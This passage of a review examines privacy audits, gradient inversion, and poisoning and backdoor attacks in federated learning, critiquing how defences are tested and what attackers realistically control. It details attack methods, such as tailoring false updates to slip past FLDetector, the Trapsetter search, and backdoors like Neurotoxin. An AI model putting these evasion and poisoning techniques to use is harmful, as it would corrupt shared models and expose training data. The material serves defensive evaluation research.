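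Audits can also report an ε that is too high. The attacker concludes that a record was present when its score passes a threshold, and many auditors try several thresholds and report the one that gives the highest ε. That threshold may have done best partly by chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recalculated published audits with corrections for this choice and got values 5% to 93% lower. Without the corrections, the audits exceeded the proven limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed.

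Annamalai and De Cristofaro acknowledge that a valid bound requires choosing the threshold on a separate set of results, but they followed the common practice of using the same set. Cebere and colleagues did so too, and argued that it was harmless because differential privacy holds for any threshold. That is true of the real error rates, but an audit only estimates them, and choosing the threshold with the best estimate tends to overstate the privacy leakage. Measured values close to the limit are therefore less reliable than they look, particularly when they come from a few hundred models. The problem should be smaller for Cebere and colleagues, who trained 5,000 models per experiment.

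### Whether parameters reveal more than the loss

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are as confusing in privacy research as in work on poisoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that "black-box" can mean access only to a model's answers or to everything the algorithm finally releases. Annamalai and De Cristofaro use the second meaning. Their attacker receives all the final parameters but uses them only to calculate the loss on one record.

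*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives the best possible test for whether a record was in the training data, under a few assumptions about how training distributes the parameters. The test depends on the parameters only through the loss. If those assumptions hold, an attacker who can work out the loss from the model's answers can run the test just as well without access to the parameters.

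In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reply that the result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most models. They show that the best test then needs the model's parameters, and they build an attack that uses them along with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the final model. The same gradient can shift the final parameters much further in a flat direction than in a steep one, so two records with equal losses can affect the parameters differently.

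This attack requires a lot of computation. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so in practice an attacker has to calculate its effect without writing it out. Suri and colleagues' theorem shows that knowing the parameters can help, but not that it helps much for an ordinary record. The experiments of Cebere and colleagues don't show this either. Their attacker did much better by inspecting one parameter than an older attacker did by checking the loss, but it could also insert gradients, which the older one could not.

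The older view still influences what researchers test. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives two reasons for studying only black-box attacks. The first is a result it cites that the best attack depends mainly on the loss. The second is that few real attackers can see a model's parameters, which is true for a model behind an online service but not in federated learning, where the server sends the parameters to every worker it picks.

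### Reconstructing images from updates

An attacker who sees a single worker's update may be able to recover the records used to compute it. For a model that predicts w·x + b from an input x, the gradient on one record is e·x with respect to w and e with respect to b, where e depends on the prediction error. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x is (3, 5) and e is 0.2, the worker sends (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and an attacker who sees these numbers can recover (3, 5) without any prior knowledge of the data or the right answer.

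With two records in the batch, the same division gives only a weighted average of the two. Against larger networks, attackers therefore start with random images, calculate the gradient those images would produce, and adjust the images until it matches the gradient they saw. Many images may fit almost equally well, so any further information about the batch narrows the search.

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that earlier attacks had relied on two such pieces of information. Some assumed that the attacker knew the labels of the private images, and some also assumed that it knew the batch normalization statistics, the means and variances that certain layers calculate from the batch and use to rescale their values. Federated learning does not require workers to share either. An attacker can sometimes work out the labels from the gradient,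 but the method needs every image in the batch to have a different label, so with ten classes it could not work for a batch of more than ten images.

According to *CENSOR* (2025), attacks that depend on these two assumptions become much weaker without them and succeed only on low-resolution images. The paper still treats reconstruction as a serious threat because some workers in a large federation have only one or a few records. Its tests use one image per batch, the easiest case for the attacker. This is sensible for testing a defence, but the results would exaggerate the danger to a hospital that trains on large batches.

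Whether the attacker has the extra information depends on how the system works. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) assumes that an attacker can obtain anything the server and workers exchange, including the normalization statistics. If workers send these statistics, a curious server has them without breaking in. The paper's attack used them to recover images from realistic updates, but only for workers the paper classes as high-risk. A designer could make this attack harder by keeping the statistics on each worker.

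Differential privacy protects against reconstruction only if the noise is added before the attacker sees the updates or the model. If workers send clean updates and a trusted server adds the noise, the proven ε limits what outsiders can learn from the model, but not what the server can learn from the updates.

### What neighbours can see

In a network without a server, the neighbours take over the server's position. *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a malicious node can apply known attacks to its neighbours' gradients and parameters. To get the gradient, it has to separate the victim's own training from the averaging. If node i first averages its neighbours' models with its own and then takes a training step, its new model is

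θᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ θⱼ − η gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient from its private data. An attacker who knows the weights and all the old models in the sum can subtract the average and is left with ηgᵢ.

In the line A–B–C, node B gives each of the three models a weight of one third. An attacker at A knows its own model and sees B's, but has to guess C's. One third of any error in that guess carries over into its estimate of B's training step. If the attacker also controls C, or has a link to it, the estimate is exact. This helps explain the finding in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that a well-connected user can see as much as a federated server.

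Neighbours also see a new model in every round, so the nodes do not get the protection against them that may come from releasing only the final model. The nodes also cannot rely on a trusted server to add noise once to the total, so each must add enough noise to hide its own gradient from a neighbour who can isolate it. If 100 nodes each add as much noise as a trusted server would have added to the sum of their gradients, the noise in that sum is ten times as large (√100).

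## Tests that made defences look stronger than they were

A privacy audit can underestimate a leak because its attack was weak, and a poisoning experiment can overestimate a defence for the same reason. Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge does not solve this, because an attacker can know everything about a system and still attack it badly. Researchers can also give the server help that a real one would not have.

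### Attacks that take shortcuts

Fang and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge to estimate an "upper bound" on the threat, but they also tell the server how many workers are compromised, which they say gives a "lower bound". Full knowledge tends to raise the measured damage and the server's information tends to lower it, so the resulting error rates are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the danger to a real system.

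The goal they gave the attacker also mattered. Besides pushing the model against its expected direction of change, they tried pushing it as far as possible in any direction. Both versions greatly harmed Krum, but the second did much less harm to the trimmed mean and the median. If they had tested only the second version, those two rules would have looked much safer, even though the attacker still had full knowledge.

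A stronger attack is not always worse for the defender. In inner product manipulation, the compromised workers calculate the average honest update, reverse it and multiply it by a number ε. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) tested two values of ε on handwritten digits, with 25% of the workers malicious and similar data on every worker. The table shows the model's accuracy. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

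| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.1% | 96.2% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 96.0% | 88.6% | 96.2% |
| Geometric median | 96.0% | 77.1% | 96.0% |

At ε = 0.5, the false updates are close enough to the honest ones to influence the results of Krum and the geometric median. A researcher who tried only ε = 100 would conclude that both rules were immune. The attacker needs the same knowledge for both values. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of poisoning, explains that many robust rules limit how far the result can be from the honest average but don't ensure that it points the same way. If the honest average is 1 and the rule allows an error of 1.5, the result can be −0.5, which moves the model backwards.

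### How 50 papers tested their defences

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and identified six common pitfalls in how those defences were tested.

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Data that are easy to defend | About 30% used only handwritten digits |
| Similar data on every worker | About 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% |
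| Few deployment settings | Only 24% tested large populations of devices |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or false labels | About 40% |
| No results for individual workers | All but 4% |

These percentages are rough. Khan and colleagues call the papers "top-tier" without explaining how they chose them, and the newest dates from 2023. In their list, only six papers (12%) used nothing but the standard digits data set, although 35 used it at least once. The 30% may be that data set's share of all data set uses in the survey, which is about 27%. They also list the attack in Yin and colleagues' test as random noise, but it used false labels.

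Two of the pitfalls can make a system look more vulnerable than it is. A slow algorithm gives the attacker more rounds to do damage, and a small group makes it more plausible that an attacker could control a fifth of the workers.

Easy data can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against Fang and colleagues' attack, with 20% of the workers compromised. With a fast training algorithm, the attack lowered accuracy on digits by only one or two percentage points. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by as much as 50%. A test on digits alone cannot show whether the defence stopped the attack or the task was so easy that the attack hardly mattered.

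### Attackers that ignore the defence

Researchers can give the attacker full knowledge of a defence and then test the defence with an attack that doesn't use that knowledge. Flipping the labels on the compromised workers' data, for example, requires no knowledge of the defence. In Fang and colleagues' tests on digits with logistic regression, label flipping raised the trimmed mean's error from 12% to 13%, while their own attack raised it to 52%. Label flipping did more damage to Krum, raising its error on images of bowel tissue from 29% to 43%.

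Fang and colleagues also proposed a filter that removes the updates that most increase the loss on a separate validation set. It often stopped the attack they had designed for the trimmed mean, but not the one for Krum. They had designed both attacks for the aggregation rule alone, so the filter's successes are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who plans for both the rule and the filter.

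A tailored attack can greatly change how well FLDetector works. The defence predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. It then looks for a group of workers whose updates are consistently far from the predictions, and removes them. When Khan and colleagues tested it on digits and clothing with small changes to the data, it caught every malicious worker and removed no honest ones. On handwritten characters from different writers, it missed every malicious worker even without a tailored attack.

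Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that uses FLDetector's predictions. Each malicious worker calculates the server's prediction for its update and shifts it in a harmful direction by the average prediction error. If updates typically miss their predictions by 0.3, the attacker can send a value 0.3 below the prediction without standing out. The next prediction starts from that false value, so the attacker can subtract another 0.3, and after ten rounds it may have moved its update by 3.

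They tried this attack in 32 combinations of data, training algorithm and share of compromised workers. Every malicious worker escaped detection in 20 of them, and at least some escaped in 30. In one test on digits with 20% of the workers compromised, FLDetector kept every malicious worker and removed 45% of the honest ones.

These figures count the workers that escaped detection. They don't measure lost accuracy, and an update that stays close to the prediction may do little harm at first. Eight of the 20 complete failures were on the handwritten characters, where FLDetector had already failed, but the result still overturns its perfect scores on digits and clothing.

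Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, found a similar weakness in centred clipping, which uses momentum to judge how far each update deviates. The defence failed completely on all three of their tasks against an attack that also uses momentum, in which the attackers send updates at an angle to the honest momentum instead of directly against it.

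Yue and colleagues also found that a defence can resist two attacks separately but fail when they are combined. FreqFed groups similar updates and averages the largest group. It withstood both inner product manipulation and Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack, but performed much worse when half the attackers used one and half used the other. It also failed against the momentum attack when only 10% of the workers were malicious, because its grouping tended to put a few false updates with the honest ones. Many studies make 20% of workers malicious and have them all use the same attack, which would miss both failures.

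Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke many published defences by tailoring attacks to them.

### Help for the defender

Researchers usually give Krum and the trimmed mean the true number of malicious workers, which a real server would have to guess. Yue and colleagues call a defence "informed" if it needs details of the attack, and warn that even "uninformed" defences can depend on hidden assumptions. For instance, a defence that looks for updates of unusual length assumes that the attacker changes the length of the updates.

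The server may also have clean data. Yue and colleagues gave two of their defences 100 reference examples that the attackers could not corrupt. The damage generally fell as the number of examples grew, so results from a test with a large reference set may not hold for a server with a small one.

FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model, relies on an even bigger advantage because the server needs to know which workers were malicious. The server stores the updates from the original training, removes the malicious workers, and reconstructs what training would have produced without them. To save time, it mostly estimates the honest workers' new updates and occasionally requests exact ones.

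When Khan and colleagues gave FedRecover a correct list, it worked well on easy data. On digits, the attack had reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. On clothing, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 64% and recovered to 72.7%. But the repaired models remained 11 percentage points below their accuracy without an attack on handwritten characters, and 19 points below it on CIFAR-10.

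An incorrect list of malicious workers did more damage. Khan and colleagues assumed that the server missed 30% of the malicious workers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones. Accuracy after FedRecover's repair was 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. In a related test on handwritten characters, the poisoned model had reached 66% before any repair, so FedRecover may have recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

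In one test with the same number of exact updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while the simpler method of restarting training with only the honest workers reached about 80%. Neither FedRecover nor FLDetector suits a network of phones, because both need a history of updates from each worker.

### Data that are too uniform

*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) notes that false updates are easier to hide when honest updates vary more. A test can understate this effect even when the workers' data differ.

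Fang and colleagues group workers by class, so workers in the same group have very similar data. A Dirichlet split gives each worker its own random mix of classes and amount of data, which Khan and colleagues show is closer to real federated data. Khan and colleagues compared the two splits using the trimmed mean on pictures of clothing. The table shows accuracy with and without Fang and colleagues' attack.

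| Split | Differences between workers | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Small | 89% | 84% |
| Groups | Large | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | Small | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet | Large | 86% | 59% |

When the clients' data differed greatly, the attack lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points under the group split and 27 under the Dirichlet split, although the models were about equally accurate without an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack reduced accuracy under the Dirichlet split further, to 51%.

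Comparisons like these need a result without an attack, because differences between workers' data can lower a defence's accuracy on their own. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* concludes that all the attacks it tested became more effective when workers had different data. On digits, the accuracy lost to inner product manipulation with ε = 0.5 rose from 7 percentage points to 26 for Krum, but fell from 19 to 10 for the geometric median. The geometric median still ended with much lower accuracy when workers had different data, but only because its accuracy without any attack had already dropped from 96% to 58%.

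Older attacks may also need new settings for this kind of data. A Little Is Enough assumes that honest values follow a bell curve and come from workers with similar data. Suppose instead that a fifth of the honest workers have unusual data and send 10, while the rest send 0. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4. An attacker that uses a bell curve to set its limit at 1.4 standard deviations above the average sends 7.6, but it could send 10 and look exactly like the workers with unusual data.

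*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, adjusted A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation to the larger variation between workers with heterogeneous data. Both attacks became significantly more effective and often did more harm than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which the paper describes as specialized attacks for such data. Earlier studies that ranked Min-Max above A Little Is Enough may therefore have compared a well-tuned attack with a badly tuned one. The result also means that a defence can pass a test against a well-known attack only because the researchers kept the attack's original settings.

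### Harm that overall accuracy hides

Khan and colleagues show that measuring overall accuracy can make an attack look milder. When they trained a model on balanced CIFAR-10 data with the trimmed mean, the attack reduced overall accuracy from 71% to 43%. After they removed 90% of the examples from every class except one, the same attack reduced it from 68% to 48%, so the model trained on unbalanced data seemed more robust.

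Most of this apparent robustness came from the common class, whose accuracy fell only from 86% to 64%. When Khan and colleagues gave every class equal weight, average accuracy fell from 52% to 27%, a loss of almost half, compared with less than a third by the usual measure. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between workers. On handwritten characters, the attacked model was 66% accurate overall but did worse than that for most workers.

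Overall accuracy is even less useful for testing defences against a backdoor, which is designed to leave it unchanged. Yue and colleagues tested DnC, a defence that removes the updates that stand out most along their main direction of variation. On a clothing dataset, DnC was fairly robust to three attacks on overall accuracy as long as fewer than half of the workers were malicious. It was still vulnerable to two backdoor attacks, 3DFed and Neurotoxin. They conclude that researchers shouldn't assume that a defence against general damage also works against targeted attacks.

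### An attack on a combined defence

Yue and colleagues combined several defences because each one they tested failed against some attack. Their Hybrid-R server applies every rule in each round and keeps the result with the smallest loss on its reference data. Hybrid-NR needs no reference data and passes the results of the different rules through FreqFed. The damage to both, averaged across the known attacks, stayed well below 10 percentage points, even when 30% to 50% of the workers were malicious.

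Yue and colleagues then designed the Trapsetter attack to find weaknesses in this combination. The attacker first trains on its own data to estimate the next honest model. It then searches nearby for the model with the lowest accuracy on its validation data, trying a grid of steps in two directions, one that undoes the latest training and one chosen at random. Finally, it calculates the false updates that would move a plain average to that model. Each malicious worker varies the size of its update and how far it searches to make the false updates harder to detect.

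When 30% to 50% of the 30 workers were malicious, Trapsetter did 5 to 15 percentage points more damage to Hybrid-R than the other attacks did. Against Hybrid-NR, the gap was sometimes slightly larger.

Trapsetter does more harm than inner product manipulation and Min-Max because it looks for a model that performs badly instead of pushing away from the honest average. The improvement did not come from knowing more about the honest workers. Yue and colleagues allow their attackers to see every worker's data, but Trapsetter never uses the honest workers' updates, which the other two attacks do use. It searches in only two directions, so a more thorough search might do even more damage.

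Yue and colleagues say that inner product manipulation, an older attack, may do more harm than Trapsetter to Krum and the trimmed mean. A defence that survives Trapsetter could therefore still fail against the older attack.

### What researchers need to report

*ByzFL* (2025) finds that federated learning still lacks a standard benchmark, and that researchers often test new defences in narrow settings with their own code and assumptions. It offers an open-source library to make tests easier to repeat. This also makes results easier to compare, but a standard set of attacks cannot include one tailored to a defence that doesn't exist yet.

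A full-knowledge test counts as evidence that a defence works only if researchers report what the attacker knew, what the attack actually used, how hard they optimized it, and what they told the defender. The table lists these details for three of the attacks above.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | What it used | How it searched | What the server had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues on Krum | All data and models, and the rule | All models, and the rule | One direction, reducing the push until Krum accepted it | The true number of malicious workers |
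| Khan and colleagues on FLDetector | All updates, and the defence | Past updates, and the server's predictions | A preset direction, with a push as large as the average prediction error | Every worker's update in every round |
| Trapsetter on Hybrid-R | All data, and the global model | The attackers' own data, and the global model | A grid in two directions | 100 clean examples |

None of these searches comes close to covering every possible false update. Researchers should report the goals, directions and strengths they tested, including those that failed, to show how thoroughly they searched. They can also run a partial-knowledge attack with the same compromised workers. If it does more harm than the full-knowledge attack, the full-knowledge attack was not close to the worst case.

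Researchers should also test how much a defence depends on the advantages given to the defender. If the server knows the true number of malicious workers, they should repeat the test with wrong guesses. If it has clean data or a list of malicious workers, they should show how quickly the defence weakens with less data or a less accurate list.

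## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who run them

Most of the attacks described so far were simulated with a hundred workers or fewer, about a fifth of them compromised. At a security conference in 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that attackers could not realistically compromise that share of a large deployed system, and that simple defences were enough to protect it against attacks on overall accuracy. Two of the four researchers worked at Google. The argument mostly concerns what an attacker can control. It is harder to establish what real attackers know, and the evidence comes mainly from outside distributed learning.

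### What it costs to control the phones

Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. Published attacks assume that up to 25% of workers are compromised, which for Gboard would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to gain control of them. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, or $6.25 billion in total, and break their security; rent a network of phones that someone else has hijacked; or hide malicious code in a popular app.

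The attacker would then have to evade Android's checks for malware and abuse. It might also need engineers to learn how the training software works and keep up with its frequent changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly, through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware.

For Gboard, realistic limits of 0.01% of phones for update poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning would mean 100,000 and one million compromised phones, respectively. These limits come from earlier publications on federated learning and from discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop in 2020. They are informed guesses about the order of magnitude, since nobody has counted compromised phones in a real system. At an estimated $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, which a government might well be willing to spend.

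The limits also assume that one machine cannot pose as multiple workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company whose system lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning.

### Attacks at realistic shares

To test these limits, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated more workers than most earlier studies had. They divided the handwritten characters of FEMNIST among 34,000 workers, a set of shopping records among 5,000, and the photographs of CIFAR-10 among 1,000. The server picked 50 workers per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

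Their attacker knew the aggregation rule and the clean data on the workers it controlled, but not the other workers' data. They tested older attacks and a new one. In the new attack, a compromised worker trains the model to do worse on clean data, then adjusts the length of the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows. The table shows accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

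| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Update poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but these figures are a weak basis for that claim. Elsewhere they write that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service, and update poisoning did more harm than that on two of the three data sets. The figures also conflict with a later part of the paper, which puts the losses on FEMNIST at about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for update poisoning. It is unclear what the test on CIFAR-10 simulated, because 0.01% of 1,000 workers is a tenth of a worker.

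Their accuracy measure also favours the server, because they recorded the highest accuracy that the model reached during training. With plain averaging, one enormous update ruins the model, and they report that it learns nothing further. If 3 of the 34,000 workers are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, it will pick a compromised one about once in 227 rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is about 89%. The best accuracy may therefore come from a model that the attacker had not yet touched. A server would have that protection only if it tested every model and kept the best, instead of releasing the last one.

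The results for robust rules are more convincing. The simplest rule, norm bounding, shortens any update longer than a limit τ to length τ and then averages the updates. The attacker knew τ, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept the loss to at most one percentage point on all three data sets at realistic shares of compromised workers. In most settings the loss stayed below one point even with 1% of workers compromised.

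Norm bounding also takes much less computation. It measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes about 12.5 million comparisons for a round with 5,000 workers. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean have stronger theoretical guarantees, but with 10% of workers compromised on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding.

Norm bounding works so well when few workers are compromised because it limits how much they can add to the average. If updates are capped at length τ and a share M of workers sends false ones, those workers add at most Mτ in a typical round. Over 5,000 rounds, the total is at most 5τ when M = 0.1%, as much as if every worker had pushed the wrong way for five rounds, and 1,000τ when M = 20%. These limits apply whatever the attacker knows, but they ignore how honest workers respond once the model has moved.

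Shejwalkar and colleagues ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers sending false updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5%.

Data poisoning had even less effect. The researchers suggest that a phone could hold at most 100 times as much false data as the average honest worker has real data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even 1,000 times the average had a negligible effect when at most 1% of workers were compromised. They therefore recommend capping the amount of data each worker can contribute.

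For banks and hospitals, they tested only data poisoning, by customers or patients who supply false records. It had no effect on a group of 50 institutions, even with plain averaging. They dismissed update poisoning because institutions sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. This is a reasonable argument against attacks by outsiders, but it does little to rule out an attack by a dishonest member of staff. They also did not test the effect of one institution sending false updates.

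Later research has not overturned the finding about small shares, but it has shown that the result depends heavily on the conditions. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 study, recorded much heavier damage with 20% of workers compromised. *PoisonedFL*, which pushes steadily in one direction, came after the 5,000-round test, so that test may understate what a patient attacker could do. The 2022 study also left out backdoors, which remain a problem in more recent tests.

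### How random selection limits an attacker

Many studies place a fixed number of compromised workers in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate what this assumption implies when the server picks workers at random. Suppose that a system has 100 workers, the server picks 10 per round, and an attack needs at least 4 compromised workers in 99% of rounds. If p is the share of workers that are compromised, the chance of getting at least 4 is

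P = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers out of 10. At p = 0.70 the formula gives 98.9%, and at p = 0.71 it gives 99.1%, so the attacker needs 71 workers. The formula treats each pick as independent, as if the server could pick the same worker twice. If it picks ten different workers, 69 are enough.

An experiment that puts 4 compromised workers in every round's sample of 10 appears to assume that 40% of workers are compromised. But if each sample were drawn at random from 100 workers, an attacker who controlled 40 of them would get 4 or more into the sample in only about 63% of rounds, and one who controlled 20 would do so in 11%. Few attacks need 4 compromised workers in every round, however, and the attacker with 20 would still have at least one in 90% of rounds.

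Chen and colleagues also consider attacks that last several rounds. They put the chance of taking part in five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call this almost impossible. The figure is correct for one particular worker. But if 10 of the 100 workers are compromised, there is about a 13% chance that each of five given rounds will include at least one of them, though not necessarily the same one.

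In a network of phones, random selection limits the attacker much more. If 0.1% of phones are compromised and the server picks 50 each round, a compromised phone appears in about one round in 20, and two or more appear together in about one round in 840. Attacks in which several phones send coordinated updates in the same round would rarely be possible.

The number of phones in each round also affects how often an attacker sees the current model, because the server sends it only to the phones it picks. To see the model in half of all rounds, an attacker must control about 1.4% of phones if the server picks 50 per round, but only 0.014% if it picks 5,000. For Gboard, that is 14 million phones or 140,000. With the same number of compromised phones, larger rounds let the attacker see the model more often but don't change its average share of the updates.

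### Defences on 14 platforms

Chen and colleagues also listed the features of 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from companies and five from universities. All 14 offer plain federated averaging. Only IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and the university-built Flower list a defence against poisoning. Six of the 14 are purely simulators. Of the eight that companies can use for real deployments, two list such a defence.

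This agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues, who wrote that applications in practice used only plain averaging. If operators kept to what these platforms offer, an attacker who assumed plain averaging would guess the aggregation rule correctly for most systems.

A list of features does not show what operators run, though, and they may add their own defences. Twelve of the 14 platforms also support differential privacy, which in federated learning often involves limiting the length of each worker's update before adding noise. An operator who uses it that way already has norm bounding, even if the platform lists no defence against poisoning.

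Six of the platforms (those from WeBank, IBM, Huawei and Baidu, plus FedScale and Flower) list secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined update. The server therefore cannot run Krum or the trimmed mean in their ordinary forms. Protecting privacy is thus another possible reason operators passed over these rules, besides saving computing time or thinking poisoning unlikely.

### Backdoors under less convenient conditions

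Chen and colleagues then tested backdoor attacks on images, text and tabular data. They used 100 workers and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server picked 10 workers per round and used plain averaging with no defence. In the "ideal" setting, workers had similar data, equally fast machines and reliable connections. In the "practical" setting, their data differed, slower machines trained for less time, and some updates never arrived.

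The researchers averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training instead of checking it only in the final model. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the data sets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the data. On hospital records, the only one of four attacks that remained consistently effective was the one that plants its backdoor in unusual inputs that honest workers rarely have. On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

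On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several workers achieved a high success rate with one particular share of malicious workers, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same time, which an operator would probably notice. Adding more malicious workers did not always make the backdoors more reliable.

These results suggest that tests under ideal conditions exaggerate how dependable backdoors are, but they don't show which assumption is responsible or isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. The practical setting changes the data, the machines and the connections all at once. The study also advises against scaling up false updates, although model replacement, one of its attacks, normally works that way.

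The study warrants caution for other reasons too. It is an unreviewed, unfinished preprint that still contains a note from one author to another. It omits its results for attacks on overall accuracy because they are incomplete, and it leaves out details, such as the triggers and target labels, that other researchers would need to repeat the tests. Its "practical" share of malicious workers, 1% to 10%, is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for update poisoning. Some of the danger it finds may therefore come from another generous assumption about the attacker's capability.

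### Is knowledge or capability the less realistic assumption?

Full knowledge is unrealistic in a network of phones. Chen and colleagues also argue that attacks using the honest workers' current updates face a timing problem. Even an attacker who could read every update would have to wait for the slowest honest worker to finish, and might not have time to compute its own update before the server stopped accepting them.

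But the evidence suggests that these systems look weak more because of how many workers the attacker is assumed to control than because of what it is assumed to know. In controlled tests, hiding the honest updates from the attacker usually reduced the damage by only a few percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues never gave their attacker the honest workers' data, and the damage still depended strongly on how many workers it controlled. For example, they describe their data poisoning attack on norm bounding as effective only when a large share of workers, such as 10%, is compromised.

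One test did reduce the attacker's knowledge. The data-poisoning attacker normally trains a copy of the model to choose its false labels. When it did not know the network's design and trained a substitute instead, the attack on FEMNIST did less damage. This confirms that knowledge can help, but the attack was already weak when the attacker controlled a realistic share of the participants.

In a very large system, the attacker may have more knowledge than it can use. Suppose it controls 100,000 phones out of a billion, and one of them receives the current model and passes it to the others. By training on their own clean data, the phones could estimate the average honest update to within about 0.003 standard deviations (1/√100,000), as long as their users resemble everyone else's. But if the server picks 50 phones per round, the attacker can send a false update only about once every 200 rounds,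 so seeing the honest updates exactly would hardly help it.

Control of a large share of the workers is more plausible when the participants are a small group of institutions. If there are five hospitals, compromising one gives the attacker 20% of the workers, the same share that many experiments assume. If the attacker can get into a hospital at all, the more doubtful assumption is that they also have full access to the other four hospitals' records.

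### What practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who work with AI in industry, which asked what outsiders can access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people took part, and 201 answered every question. The table shows their answers about third-party access. The rows do not add up to 100% because some people skipped questions.

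| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Only 1.8% of participants, about five people, gave outsiders access to all four. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders only send queries and see the outputs. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than is realistic, but that every type of attack they considered was possible against some real systems.

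Closed training data may not be secret. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources. An attacker could find much of that data and might be able to alter it at the source. Of all participants, 48.1% took a model that someone else had trained and trained it further on their own data. If that model is public, an attacker knows the starting parameters, and knowing them helped considerably in some of the privacy audits.

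The survey also suggests that researchers assume attackers are too capable. Of 16 poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of participants drew that proportion of their data from public sources. Most either used little or no public data or relied on it heavily.

The survey was not about distributed learning, and some of its figures would be misleading there. For example, a company may keep its model closed to the public and still send it to every phone that takes part in training. The researchers recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so there is no response rate, and people who care about security may have been more likely to reply. The questions about third parties also leave out what employees can access.

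Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) used case studies instead of a survey in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar at which people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". One case study looked at a company's detector for phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 pages in one month. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

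This sample could have missed the most skilful attackers. The researchers looked only at pages the detector classified with low confidence, and it might have classified a carefully optimized page as harmless with high confidence. In their slides, the researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Another case study covered a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector whose workings were hidden. The teams in first and third place relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winners needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker can therefore make up for missing knowledge with experience or patience, which query counts don't measure.

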